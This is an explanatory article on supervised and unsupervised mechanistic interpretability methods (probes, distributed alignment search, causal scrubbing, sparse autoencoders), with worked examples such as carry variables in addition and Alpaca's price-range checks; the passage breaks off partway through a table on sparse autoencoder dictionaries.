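# Supervised and Unsupervised Mechanistic Interpretability: When a Causal Target Helps and When It Biases the Findings

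## What makes an interpretability method supervised or unsupervised?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by studying the parts inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples, and the engineers who run the procedure generally do not know what method the network has learned for solving the task. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, shows why the method can matter with the example of a language model that refuses a user's request. An internal representation of toxicity may have caused the refusal, or the mere mention of a demographic group may have done so. Either cause produces the same refusal, but a model that tracks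 toxicity itself is more likely to behave well on new requests.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two broad approaches to finding mechanisms in a neural network. One breaks the network into components and then tries to work out what each does. The other starts with concepts the network might use and looks for components that correspond to them. Researchers usually call a method supervised if it is given the concept or algorithm in advance, and unsupervised if it works from the network's activity alone. The distinction is loose because a single analysis often combines both kinds of step.

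### Basic concepts

Most of this work concerns language models, networks that split a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next token. A language model processes its input in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and turns it into a new list, so in "Paris is on the continent of" the token "Paris" has one list after the first layer and another after the second. Each list is called an activation vector, and each entry in it is called a neuron. A vector with three entries might be (0.3, −1.2, 0.8); those in a language model have hundreds or thousands.

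A feature is a unit into which a method divides an activation vector. A feature can be a single neuron, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Many methods therefore use weighted sums of neurons, such as 0.6 times neuron 4 plus 0.8 times neuron 9. Each weighted sum corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activation vectors, and several directions span a subspace.

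A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vision network that recognises rectangles. Some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles.

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for computing each from others. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses a causal model of two-digit addition. Its inputs are the tens digit and the ones digit of each number. A variable called the carry is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The front part of the answer is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry, and the final digit is the last digit of the sum of the ones digits. For 17 + 25, the ones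 digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1, the front part is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. The rules also determine that the answer would be 32 if someone set the carry to 0 without changing the inputs or the other rules.

Suppose a researcher intervenes on a language model by running it on "the capital of France is" and replacing one of its activation vectors with the vector the model produces on "the capital of Italy is". If the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the vector held information that the answer depends on. Sharkey and colleagues note that this experiment detects only what differs between the two prompts. It misses information common to both, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

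This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The network runs on the base input (the prompt about France), and the source input (the prompt about Italy) supplies the replacement. A researcher who has a causal model can make the same swap in the model and in the network and compare the results. In the benchmark's example, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry. Copying the carry from source to base makes the causal model output 32. If copying some feature of the activation vector also makes the network output 32, that is some evidence that the feature represents the carry. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the causal model agree.

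### Labels, causal models and no target

A probe is the simplest supervised method. The researcher records activation vectors on many inputs, labels each one with the value of a concept, and trains a small classifier to predict that value from the vector. To probe for the carry in addition, the researcher collects a model's vectors on many sums, labels each sum with its carry, 0 or 1, and tests the trained classifier on sums outside its training set. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about the carry, but not that the network uses it, because the classifier can rely on anything in the vector that correlates with the label.

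Distributed alignment search (DAS) takes its supervision from a causal model. It learns a linear subspace of the activation vector such that swapping the values in that subspace between two inputs makes the network behave as the causal model predicts. The researcher has to supply pairs of inputs and a causal model that gives the expected output after each swap, rather than just labels.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of supervision can differ. Dalton studied sums of two, four and six digits in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of its training. Linear probes recovered the carry from the activation vectors about equally well at an early checkpoint and in the final model. Dalton then tried to control the carry, using pairs of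 problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that changing that carry should alter only one digit of the answer. He counted a swap as a success only if the model gave the complete answer that the causal model predicted. On 64 pairs kept out of training, a variant of DAS succeeded on one pair (1.6%) at the early checkpoint and eight (12.5%) in the final model. Plain activation patching, which replaced the vectors for the eight tokens just before the relevant column, never succeeded. Pushing the activations along the directions that the probes had found also failed.

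So for the same variable in the same network, the labels were easy to predict but the causal model's predictions mostly failed. Dalton leaves the reason open. The network may spread the carry over many places or represent it in a way that no linear subspace captures. But the interventions may also have targeted the wrong locations, the optimisation may have fallen short, or the network may have no carry variable at all.

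Other methods have no target. Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the directions along which a collection of activation vectors varies most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each vector as a sum of a few of them. Neither needs labels or a causal model, and neither shows what its directions mean. To name an SAE feature, a researcher or a language model typically looks at the passages on which the feature is most active and guesses what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues warn that human beliefs enter at this step too. Interpreters may project familiar concepts onto a network that uses unfamiliar ones, and the procedure often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

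Papers use the word "supervised" differently. The survey by Mueller and colleagues applies it to any search that needs labelled data or a hypothesised causal graph, so both probes and DAS count as supervised. The benchmark uses it only for methods that learn their features from a causal model. Of the methods it tests for locating variables, only DAS meets this definition.

### Building, selecting and scoring features

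In the benchmark's procedure, a researcher who wants to locate a variable such as the carry builds features from the activation vector, selects those that supposedly stand for the variable, and scores the result. Supervision comes in when a causal model guides any of these steps, and it can guide each one independently of the others.

The benchmark uses a feature selection mask, a learned on/off choice for each available feature. Training adjusts these choices so that exchanging the "on" features makes the network agree with the causal model as often as possible. The mask works on single neurons, principal components and SAE features. DAS needs no mask because it constructs its subspace for one particular variable from the start. Whole-state patching, the simplest method in the comparison, exchanges the entire activation vector and requires no training.

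| Method | Building the features | Selecting the features | Scoring the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | No causal model: the vector as it stands | No selection: the entire vector | Causal model |
| Neurons with a mask | No causal model: the network's own dimensions | Causal model | Causal model |
| PCA with a mask | No causal model: directions of greatest variance | Causal model | Causal model |
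| SAE with a mask | No causal model: dictionary fitted to activations | Causal model | Causal model |
| DAS | Causal model | No separate step | Causal model |

The SAE with a mask is partly unsupervised and partly supervised. Its features are unsupervised because its developers trained the dictionary to reconstruct activation vectors on general text, without using the addition task. But the mask selects the few features that represent the carry under the guidance of a causal model that contains a carry. A dictionary with n entries allows 2ⁿ selections, so with thousands of entries the hypothesis guides a search over an enormous space. This search is still narrower than that of DAS, which can turn its subspace to any orientation, because a mask can only keep or drop existing directions. Supervision in this sense is a matter of degree, and it is useful to describe a method by how much the causal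 model can shape the features at each step.

Even whole-state patching depends partly on the target. The benchmark tests it at every layer and at a few token positions, keeps the highest-scoring position at each layer, and reports the best layer's score alongside the average. The causal model therefore affects which location is chosen, but not what the method exchanges there.

A researcher can also use an SAE without a causal model. The SAE is then usually scored by how accurately its dictionary reconstructs the activation vectors, or by how well a written description of a feature predicts where it will be active. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes both as evidence of association. A low reconstruction error shows that the dictionary describes the activations well, but only an intervention can provide evidence on whether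 the network's output depends on a given dictionary entry.

### What-then-where and where-then-what

Méloux and colleagues describe the methods by the order in which they look for the two components of what they consider a complete explanation: an algorithm (the "what") and its place in the network (the "where"). An alignment map links the two by assigning to each pattern of activations a value of some variable in the algorithm. They require the map to be consistent, meaning that translating the activations and then applying the algorithm's rule must give the same value as letting the network compute its next step and then translating the result. For example, if translating the activations for the digits 7 and 5 and applying the rule for addition gives a carry of 1, then letting the network run and translating the result should also give 1.

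In a what-then-where search, the researcher proposes a candidate algorithm and then looks for parts of the network's state that behave like the algorithm's variables under intervention. DAS is one such method, and IIA is the usual measure of success. Méloux and colleagues observe that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test, so in practice researchers write down a few by hand.

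In a where-then-what search, the researcher first finds a circuit, typically by intervening on components one at a time and keeping those that affect the output. The researcher evaluates the circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different output from the whole network. The researcher then interprets the parts and tries to assemble an algorithm from them. This last step is the difficult one, because a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly may still be unintelligible.

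The distinction between what-then-where and where-then-what is a poor match for the one between supervised and unsupervised. For example, a language model should complete the well-known test sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A search for the circuit behind this behaviour needs no theory of how the network finds the name, but a person must still define the task, write sentences of this form, and usually specify the correct completion. Sharkey and colleagues count the choice of task as a step that starts from human concepts, even in a procedure otherwise aimed at discovery. A probe, by contrast, starts with a concept but needs no algorithm connecting that concept to the output. The SAE with a mask mixes the two orders, since it decomposes first and then searches for a named variable. Neither order guarantees a single answer, as Méloux and colleagues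 found in networks small enough to list every candidate.

### Three meanings of ground truth

Papers that compare interpretability methods often speak of ground truth, and the phrase covers claims of very different strength.

Ground truth may refer to an algorithm that somebody built into the network, in which case it concerns the network itself. Researchers can compile a simple program into a network's weights, or train a network under constraints that force it to follow a given causal structure. Mueller and colleagues used the second approach for one part of their benchmark, training a network to solve the sentence-completion task above with a circuit of their own design. They could then check which of the circuit's connections each circuit-finding method recovered.

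The phrase may also refer to an algorithm that is correct for the task, whether or not a network implements it. For example, adding column by column with a carry gives the right sum for any two whole numbers.

Finally, people sometimes use the term for an algorithm that a researcher only conjectures the network follows. When Mueller and colleagues search a pretrained language model for the carry, they score every method against a causal model that they present as a hypothesis. A low score may mean that the method is weak, or that the language model does not implement the hypothesized algorithm.

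An algorithm can solve a task correctly without being the one the network uses. For example, there is more than one way to add modulo 100, where only the last two digits of a sum are kept, so that 80 + 35 gives 15. The schoolbook procedure adds the columns with a carry and drops the hundreds. Another procedure places the numbers 0 to 99 around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and represents each number as a turn through that many hundredths of the circle. To add 17 and 25, it combines turns of 61.2 and 90 degrees into a turn of 151.2 degrees, which is the position of 42. Sums above 99 need no special treatment because the turn continues past the starting point.

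*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an account of a small transformer (the standard architecture of language models) that learned to do modular addition in this second way. The network represents the inputs by the sines and cosines of their angles and combines them by the trigonometric formulas for the sum of two angles, for example

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

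Each candidate answer then receives a score that is highest when its own angle matches the combined one. A single circle barely separates neighbouring answers. In the example modulo 100, if the score is the cosine of the difference in angle, 42 scores 1 and 43 scores 0.998. The network therefore runs the same computation on several circles at once, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. On a circle where that angle is seven times as large, 43 scores only 0.905, and adding the scores from all the circles makes the correct answer stand out. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

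Both procedures give the same answer to every sum, so no test of the network's answers can tell them apart. The schoolbook procedure has a carry variable, which is 1 for 17 + 25, and setting it to 0 changes the answer from 42 to 32, whereas the rotating procedure has no such variable. A sufficiently flexible probe might still predict the carry from the activations of a network that uses the rotating procedure, even though the network never uses the carry, because the activations determine both numbers and the numbers determine the carry.

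The rotation result comes from a small network that learned a single task, so it does not settle how large language models add. The limited evidence on larger models gives the carry little support. In the benchmark, DAS reached an IIA of only 65% for the carry at its best layer in Llama-3.1 8B, and the results for Gemma-2 2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues conclude that these models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a form that their methods cannot capture. The schoolbook hypothesis can still hold in some networks. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) presents a small transformer that builds an explicit representation of the carry when it learns multiplication from suitably formatted examples, and contrasts it with earlier studies of large pretrained models, which found a collection of heuristics that each work for a certain range of inputs. Whether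 the carry is the right hypothesis depends on the network and its training data.

Researchers disagree about how much a causal target should guide the search, since a correct algorithm may still be the wrong one to search for. Supporters value causal targets because they make claims testable. A causal model predicts a specific output after each intervention, and the network can fail to produce it, as Olmo-3 mostly did in Dalton's experiment. Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt with a different internal state remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Critics answer that supervised methods find what researchers designed them to look for. Sharkey and colleagues object that probes can identify only concepts that somebody has already thought to define. The survey by Mueller and colleagues raises a more serious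 worry, that methods that optimise a subspace could in theory learn a concept the original network did not contain. The survey adds that a failed search does not show how the hypothesis was wrong. Much depends on whether researchers can keep the evidence for a hypothesis separate from the search it guided, and the two sides disagree about how likely that is. Unsupervised methods still need assumptions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) points out that their objectives typically have many equivalent solutions, so a further constraint is needed to choose among them.

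## How is a hypothesised algorithm tested against a network?

A researcher can test a hypothesised algorithm by changing one of its variables, working out how the answer should change, and making the corresponding change inside the network. Christopher Potts of Stanford, one of the developers of DAS, gives an example in his annotations to a song about interpretability methods that he posted in June 2026. A language model correctly completes "2 * (3 + 5) =" with 16. The hypothesis is that the model adds the numbers in the brackets, stores the sum at some site (a particular layer and token), and multiplies it by 2.

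### A single interchange intervention

The base input is 2 * (3 + 5), which has an inner sum of 8. The source input is 3 * (2 + 1), which has an inner sum of 3 and an answer of 9. In the causal model, the researcher keeps the base input but sets the inner sum to 3. The multiplier is still 2, so the causal model outputs 2 * 3 = 6.

The researcher makes the same change in the network by replacing the base's activation vector with the source's at the supposed site of the inner sum, then running the later layers. An output of 6 agrees with the hypothesis and is hard to explain otherwise, because 6 is not the answer to either input.

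Other outputs would suggest that the site holds something else. If it held the multiplier, the network would compute 3 × 8 = 24. If it held the finished answer, the output would be 9. If it held nothing that the answer depends on, the output would stay at 16. A single success is only weak evidence, as Potts notes, and the evidence is stronger if the swap works for all relevant inputs.

### From single swaps to causal abstraction

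Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) summarises many such swaps:

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ [N(b ← s) = A(b ← s)]

D is the set of base and source pairs, and |D| is the number of pairs. N(b ← s) is the network's output on the base b after it receives part of its state from the source s. A(b ← s) is the hypothesised algorithm's output on b after it receives the corresponding variable from s. The square bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. The score needs to be compared with chance, since a network that outputs only yes or no will often match by luck.

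An algorithm that passes every possible test of this kind is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it correctly describes the network's causal structure while leaving out detail. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, express the condition roughly as follows:

τ(N(x; i)) = A(τ(x); τ(i))

N(x; i) is the network's state on input x after an intervention i, A(…) is the algorithm's state after the matching intervention, and the alignment map τ translates network states into algorithm states. For every input and every intervention that τ covers, intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Trained networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA)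 to measure how close they come.

The idea began outside neural network research. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare it to describing the weather or an economy with a few large-scale variables instead of many small ones. They note that networks are much easier to test than either, because a researcher can measure and set every number inside them exactly.

### Why the choice of neurons can hide a variable

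A network can fail the test even though it contains the variable. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to give the values of two hidden neurons. The network adds these values and outputs "true" if the total is above 1.8.

The neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 on the base input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source input (1, 1). In the causal model, copying the first input from source to base makes both inputs true, so the answer should change to "true". But if a researcher copies only the first neuron's value, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "false".

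The problem is that the first input affects both neurons. Changing it from 0 to 1 moves the activation vector along the direction (0.94, 0.34). If the researcher swaps the vector's position along that direction, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, the total rises to 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as predicted. The two tests use the same network and hypothesis and differ only in the alignment map.

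### How DAS learns what to exchange

In the tiny network, a researcher can read the right direction off the weights. DAS learns it for networks where this is impossible. It edits the base vector by the formula

b′ = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

- b is the activation vector at the chosen site on the base input, with n entries.
- s is the vector at the same site on the source input.
- R is a matrix with d rows and n columns. Each row is a direction of length 1, and the rows are at right angles to each other. Together they span the subspace that DAS exchanges.
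- Rb and Rs are lists of d numbers that give the positions of the two vectors along those directions.
- Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped. It turns the d differences in Rs − Rb back into a change to the full vector.
- b′ is the edited vector, from which the network continues its computation.

Suppose the vectors have two entries, with b = (1, 2) and s = (4, −1), and R has the single row (0.6, 0.8). The base's position along this direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the source's is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.6. The difference is 1.6 − 2.2 = −0.6. Multiplying the direction by −0.6 gives (−0.36, −0.48), so

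b′ = (1, 2) + (−0.36, −0.48) = (0.64, 1.52).

The edited vector takes the source's position along (0.6, 0.8), which is 1.6, and keeps the base's position along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), which is −0.4. If R had as many rows as the vector has entries, the edit would replace the whole vector, which is whole-state patching.

DAS starts with random directions and improves them by training. For each pair of inputs, the causal model supplies the answer that the network should give after the swap, such as 6 in Potts's example. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct answer is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to that answer after the edit. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.9 gives 0.11. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the total loss over many pairs. The network's weights and the causal model's rules stay fixed, so only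 the directions change. Researchers disagree about whether this training can still produce effects that the network does not use on its own.

Plain DAS leaves the researcher to choose d, the number of directions. A vector with 1,024 entries allows 1,024 choices, and trying them all would take too long. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced, learns this number along with the directions. It rotates the entire vector into new coordinates and gives each variable a block of them with adjustable ends. Coordinate k then receives a weight between 0 and 1:

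m = σ((k − start)/β) · σ((end − k)/β)

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharp the ends of the block are. If the block runs from 0 to 10 and β is 1, coordinate 8 takes 88% of its value from the source and coordinate 12 takes 12%. These partial weights let gradient descent move the ends of the block gradually. Training lowers β until almost every weight is close to 0 or 1, and the final test rounds the weights so that each coordinate comes entirely from either the base or the source. The researcher must still choose which layers and tokens to search.

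### The hierarchical-equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z. The correct answer is "true" if w matches x and y matches z, or if neither pair matches, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a small three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, even for objects absent from its training data.

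They compared three causal models, all of which also solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether w equals x and whether y equals z, then compares the two results. The second stores only whether w equals x and leaves the rest to the final step. The third stores only the identity of w.

In the network's first layer, DAS reached an IIA of up to 100% for the model with both equality relations. A search over groups of neurons reached only 60% for the same model. The model with only the left-hand relation scored up to 99%, which is unsurprising because it is a less detailed version of the same algorithm. The model that stores the identity of w scored at most 55%, close to chance. These scores may be somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of three training runs and Geiger and colleagues measured them on the data used to train the directions.

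Even when IIA is high, it can be unclear what a variable represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied the language model BERT after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". But they could split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words. The network had apparently stored the words rather than the relation between them. In the hierarchical-equality network, the same check gave an IIA of only about 50%, which suggests that this network did compute the relation.

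### The Alpaca price study

Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion weights. They asked it to say yes if an amount lay between two prices and no otherwise. With a range of $1.30 to $8.55, the right answer is yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They used only ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because the model made errors outside those limits.

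They tested four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

| Causal model | What the intervention exchanges | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper price | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
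| Bracket identity | The range as a single unit | 72% | about 60% |

These hypotheses can predict different results for the same swap. Suppose the base asks whether $1 lies between $2 and $6, and the source asks whether $9 lies between $3 and $8. The answer to both is no, because the base amount fails only the lower check and the source amount fails only the upper one. The boundary models predict that copying the result of the lower check from the source into the base changes the answer to yes. Copying the source's midpoint ($5.50) or entire range ($3 to $8) still gives no, because $1 is still too low.

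The two boundary models scored about as well as Alpaca's accuracy allowed, since a causal model that always gives the right answer will normally disagree with a network that gets 15% of the questions wrong. The midpoint and bracket models improved on random directions by only 10 to 12 percentage points, compared with 36 to 40 for the boundary models. Wu and colleagues therefore concluded that Alpaca checks the boundaries.

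The learned directions also worked on new inputs. Directions trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 worked equally well for $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was still 83% when irrelevant text came before the question or when the prompt asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". These results are good evidence that the directions don't fit only one prompt, though every test kept the basic form of the question.

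The case against the other two models is weaker. Wu and colleagues searched only seven of the 32 layers, and only the tokens from the amount onwards. The price range comes earlier in the prompt, so Alpaca could represent it as a unit there and the search would miss it. For the midpoint model, they aligned only the midpoint, not the width of the range. The results are evidence that these variables can't easily be exchanged at the sites they searched, but Alpaca could represent them elsewhere or in another form.

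The developers of DAS have since repeated the hierarchical-equality experiment with pyvene, their software library for interventions. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger describes HyperDAS, which uses a second network to choose where to intervene, based on a plain-language description of the concept. He says it has worked in a very simple setting. Other researchers have questioned what a high IIA means. Potts reports a dispute over whether DAS can find illusory structure, and a proof that very powerful non-linear alignment maps can find arbitrary structure. He also describes work from 2026 showing that interventions push activation vectors away from those the network normally produces.

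### Causal scrubbing

DAS searches for the alignment that makes a hypothesis fit best, whereas causal scrubbing tries to falsify a complete hypothesis that already specifies where each variable is. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the method in 2022. A hypothesis about a network implies that some differences between inputs do not matter to a given component. Causal scrubbing replaces the component's activation with one from another input that differs only in those supposedly irrelevant ways, then measures whether the network's performance drops.

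Suppose a network decides whether either of the first two numbers in a list is greater than 3, and a researcher thinks component A checks the first number. The first number passes the check in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on the second list should work equally well on the first. The hypothesis also implies that the third number is irrelevant, so the researcher can take it from any list. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis permits. It tests whether performance stays the same, whereas an interchange intervention usually tests whether the answer changes as predicted.

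Redwood's researchers used the method on induction, a language model's ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model should predict "ley". The model splits the name into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". The standard explanation involves two attention heads, components that move information between tokens. A head in the first layer copies information about "urs" onto the next token, "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head in the second layer finds the "ley" that followed the earlier "urs" and copies it to the output.

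An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, then copies values from the tokens that match. The standard explanation of induction heads specifies where the queries, keys and values should come from, so *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* could test each one separately in a small two-layer language model. On text where induction was likely to help, the model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the induction heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 difference the scrubbed model recovered.

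Scrubbing only the values recovered 90%, only the keys 79% and only the queries 51%. Scrubbing all three together recovered just 35%, so the researchers rejected the simple explanation. They then allowed the queries and keys to depend on the last three tokens instead of one, to capture the match on both "D" and "urs" in the example. They also allowed for first-layer heads that pick out repeated occurrences of the same token. One version of the new hypothesis recovered 91%, but it left several of these heads unrestricted. A more specific version recovered 86%. The separate scores showed that the account of the queries was the weakest part.

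Researchers have not agreed on a score at which a hypothesis passes. One of the authors later commented that they did not really know what scores such as 20% or 50% meant, but would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* takes a more formal approach. It uses statistical tests to check, for example, whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour and whether it contains unnecessary parts, and applies them to six circuits from earlier research.

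Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the data, the method cannot show which of them a component detects. A hypothesis can score too well if it leaves out a part of the network that normally suppresses the correct answer, because scrubbing that part improves performance. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add whatever details to a hypothesis would change its score the most.

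### Choices that affect the result

In the Alpaca study, the boundary checks clearly beat the two alternatives, but a fifth hypothesis that nobody tested might have done better. The result also depends on how much of the algorithm the researcher spells out. When Redwood Research tested a small network that judges whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced, pairs of claims about its mechanism recovered 88% and 84% of its performance, but all three claims together recovered 72%. A detailed hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail. A vague hypothesis can therefore score higher without being a better explanation.

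The input pairs determine which explanations the test can separate. Mueller and colleagues give an example in which a model answering a multiple-choice question might first find the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. Suppose the right answer is D, the fourth option, in the base question, and the second option in the source question, where it is labelled with a letter that does not appear in the base. Copying the position from the source to the base should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base. Copying the answer's letter should make it give the source's letter. If both questions used A to D in the usual order, both swaps would lead to B, and the test could not distinguish the two variables.

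Mueller and colleagues exclude every pair in which the model gets either input wrong. This makes sense if the aim is to explain how the model succeeds, but it discards evidence about how it fails. Gemma-2 2B, one of the models in their benchmark, answers only 65% of the addition questions correctly, so the filter removes a large share of its behaviour. Wu and colleagues tested the left and right boundary model separately on questions Alpaca got wrong. The best IIA was 71%, compared with 88% on questions it got right. They took this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in both cases and sometimes narrowly misses the right answer.

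Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that a researcher who tests the wrong alignments between algorithm and network may miss causal structure. Searching more sites in the network reduces this risk but makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. Potts raises this as a criticism of DAS, which researchers often train on nearly every activation vector in a model. A separate set of test pairs helps, particularly if the researcher uses it only after choosing the site.

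A hypothesis's score depends partly on how flexible the alignment map is. In the hierarchical-equality network, the same hypothesis scored 60% when its variables were mapped to groups of neurons and 100% when they were mapped to learned directions, so a map that is too rigid can miss a real variable. But a high score is weaker evidence when the map is very flexible, because such a map can fit hypotheses that have little to do with how the network works.

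Geiger argues in his talk that researchers should state in advance what counts as success. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the variables, pairs and sites until the hypothesis they favour passes. He praises Redwood Research for holding itself to its tests and being realistic about failure.

### When the input pairs favour the hypothesis

Potts acknowledges that interchange interventions work best when the base and source inputs have the same form, as 2 * (3 + 5) and 3 * (2 + 1) do. It is much less clear how to pair either of these with (1 + 2) * (3 + 5), which has two inner sums and brackets in different places. The researcher has to decide which sum and which tokens correspond to those in the original pair. It is easier to leave such problems out, but Potts says that researchers might "stack the deck" in favour of their hypothesis by doing so.

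He presents this as a risk, without claiming that it invalidates particular results. In the arithmetic example, suppose a researcher matches the pair even more closely by using 2 * (2 + 1) as the source, so that both problems have the same multiplier. The causal model still predicts 6 after the swap, but 6 is now also the source's answer, so a site that held only the finished answer would pass the test. A dataset of such pairs could give an IIA of 100% for the inner sum at a site that does not store it.

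Leaving out unusual problems instead limits what the test covers. The test may correctly show that the network computes an inner sum for problems of the form a * (b + c), but it gives no evidence about (1 + 2) * (3 + 5), where the network might use another method. Researchers can reduce both weaknesses by choosing pairs for which rival explanations predict different outputs and by including problems outside the original template. According to Potts, methods such as SAEs avoid this difficulty because they do not need matched pairs, though they have drawbacks of their own.

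### What a failed test shows

A failed test is easiest to interpret when the researcher has fixed the algorithm, the site and the alignment map in advance. A single swap with the wrong result then shows that this algorithm, aligned in this way, does not describe the network exactly, but not which part of the claim is wrong. In the tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true, the only mistake was swapping single neurons.

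A low IIA after a DAS search means only that training found no directions that worked. The explanations that Dalton left open for the carry in Olmo-3 apply to any such failure, and Wu and colleagues add that the network may use an algorithm nobody has tested. They ran each search three times and reported the best result because gradient descent can get stuck on a poor solution.

A failure to find a variable is more informative if the same procedure finds another variable in the same network. Wu and colleagues found the boundary checks in Alpaca, so their search can work on that model. The method is therefore less likely to be the reason for the midpoint's low scores, although the midpoint could still be harder to find than a yes-or-no variable.

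## How do methods work without a hypothesis, and what do they assume instead?

A researcher who has no algorithm to test, or whose candidates have all failed, can look for structure in the network's activity. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of directions. Potts recalls that from May 2024 to March 2025 many researchers spoke of interpretability as if SAEs were the whole field. Interest in SAEs has since fallen.

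### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is, and the decoder adds up the active entries to rebuild the vector:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

- x is the activation vector, and x̂ is its reconstruction.
- z contains one number for each dictionary entry, its activity. Most of these numbers are zero.
- W_enc and b_enc are the encoder's weights and offsets.
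- f is a function that turns weak or negative values into zeros. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero.
- W_dec has one column for each dictionary entry, which is that entry's direction. The columns usually have length 1.
- b_dec is a fixed offset.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the activities, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, an SAE with a large dictionary could learn to copy x almost unchanged, which would explain nothing. Some SAEs enforce sparsity directly instead. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest values in z and sets the rest to zero.

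For a sense of scale, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. Each dictionary had 73,728 entries, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time, depending on the setting. Training each SAE took 500 million tokens of text and about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

This loss can leave more than one solution open.

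### Two dictionaries for the same vectors

Joshi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can mix the values in z in any reversible way without changing the reconstruction, as long as the decoder undoes the mixing. If one solution has separate entries for speech and music, an equally accurate solution blends speech and music in both entries. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these mixtures, but not always all.

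Suppose a network represents eight compass headings as arrows of length 1 in a plane. East is (1, 0), north is (0, 1) and northeast is (0.71, 0.71). An SAE with only four dictionary entries has to represent all eight, and it can do so in two ways:

| | Dictionary of N, E, S, W | Dictionary of NE, SE, SW, NW |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1 × N | 0.71 × NW + 0.71 × NE |
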